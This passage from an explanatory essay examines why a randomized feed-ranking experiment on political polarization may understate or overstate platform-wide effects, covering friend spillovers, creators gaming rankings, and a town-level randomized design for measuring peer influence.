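Friends are one reason. Suppose a ranking makes each user less polarized by 0.027 SD directly, and each person also moves by a fraction b of the average change among her friends. If everyone gets the ranking, then:

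total effect = direct effect ÷ (1 − b)

If b is 0.5, the total is 0.054 SD, twice the direct effect. If people react against their friends and b is −0.3, the total is 0.021 SD. An experiment that randomizes individuals measures only the direct effect, because either few friends have the new ranking or their influence reaches the treated and control groups about equally and cancels out.

Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did. They cite evidence that less polarized users like and share fewer polarizing posts, so fewer of their friends would see them. A platform could also change feeds on phones. If constructive posts reached more people across the platform, politicians and journalists might write more of them.

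Shared norms could add to the effect. Someone whose feed alone becomes more civil still has friends who see plenty of insults and consider them normal. If everyone's feed changed, she might also come to believe that others disapprove of insults, and stop posting them.

But creators can also learn to satisfy a ranking without becoming more constructive. The researchers dropped a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly responded to comment length. If a whole platform had used it, people could have gained readers just by writing longer comments. Good material might also run short. The ranker that added news drew on 95 outlets, which is plenty for 1,400 people, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users might need many more sources, including worse ones. And if a new ranking made the app duller for everyone, people might follow their friends to a rival with a more hostile feed.

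The researchers suspect that their experiment lasted long enough to measure "equilibrium effects". It may have been long enough to measure how individuals adjust to their own feeds, but it gave friends and creators almost nothing to adjust to.

Researchers could measure the influence of friends by randomizing whole towns, changing the feeds of 10% of users in some, 50% in others and 90% in the rest. They could then compare people whose own feeds stayed the same but who had more or fewer friends with changed feeds. This is much less precise than randomizing individuals, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. If 2% of the variation in attitudes is between towns, 10,000 participants spread over 100 towns would provide about as much information as 3,400 people randomized individually. Even this design couldn't show what creators with a national audience would do if every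 feed changed at once, because only part of their audience would have changed feeds.
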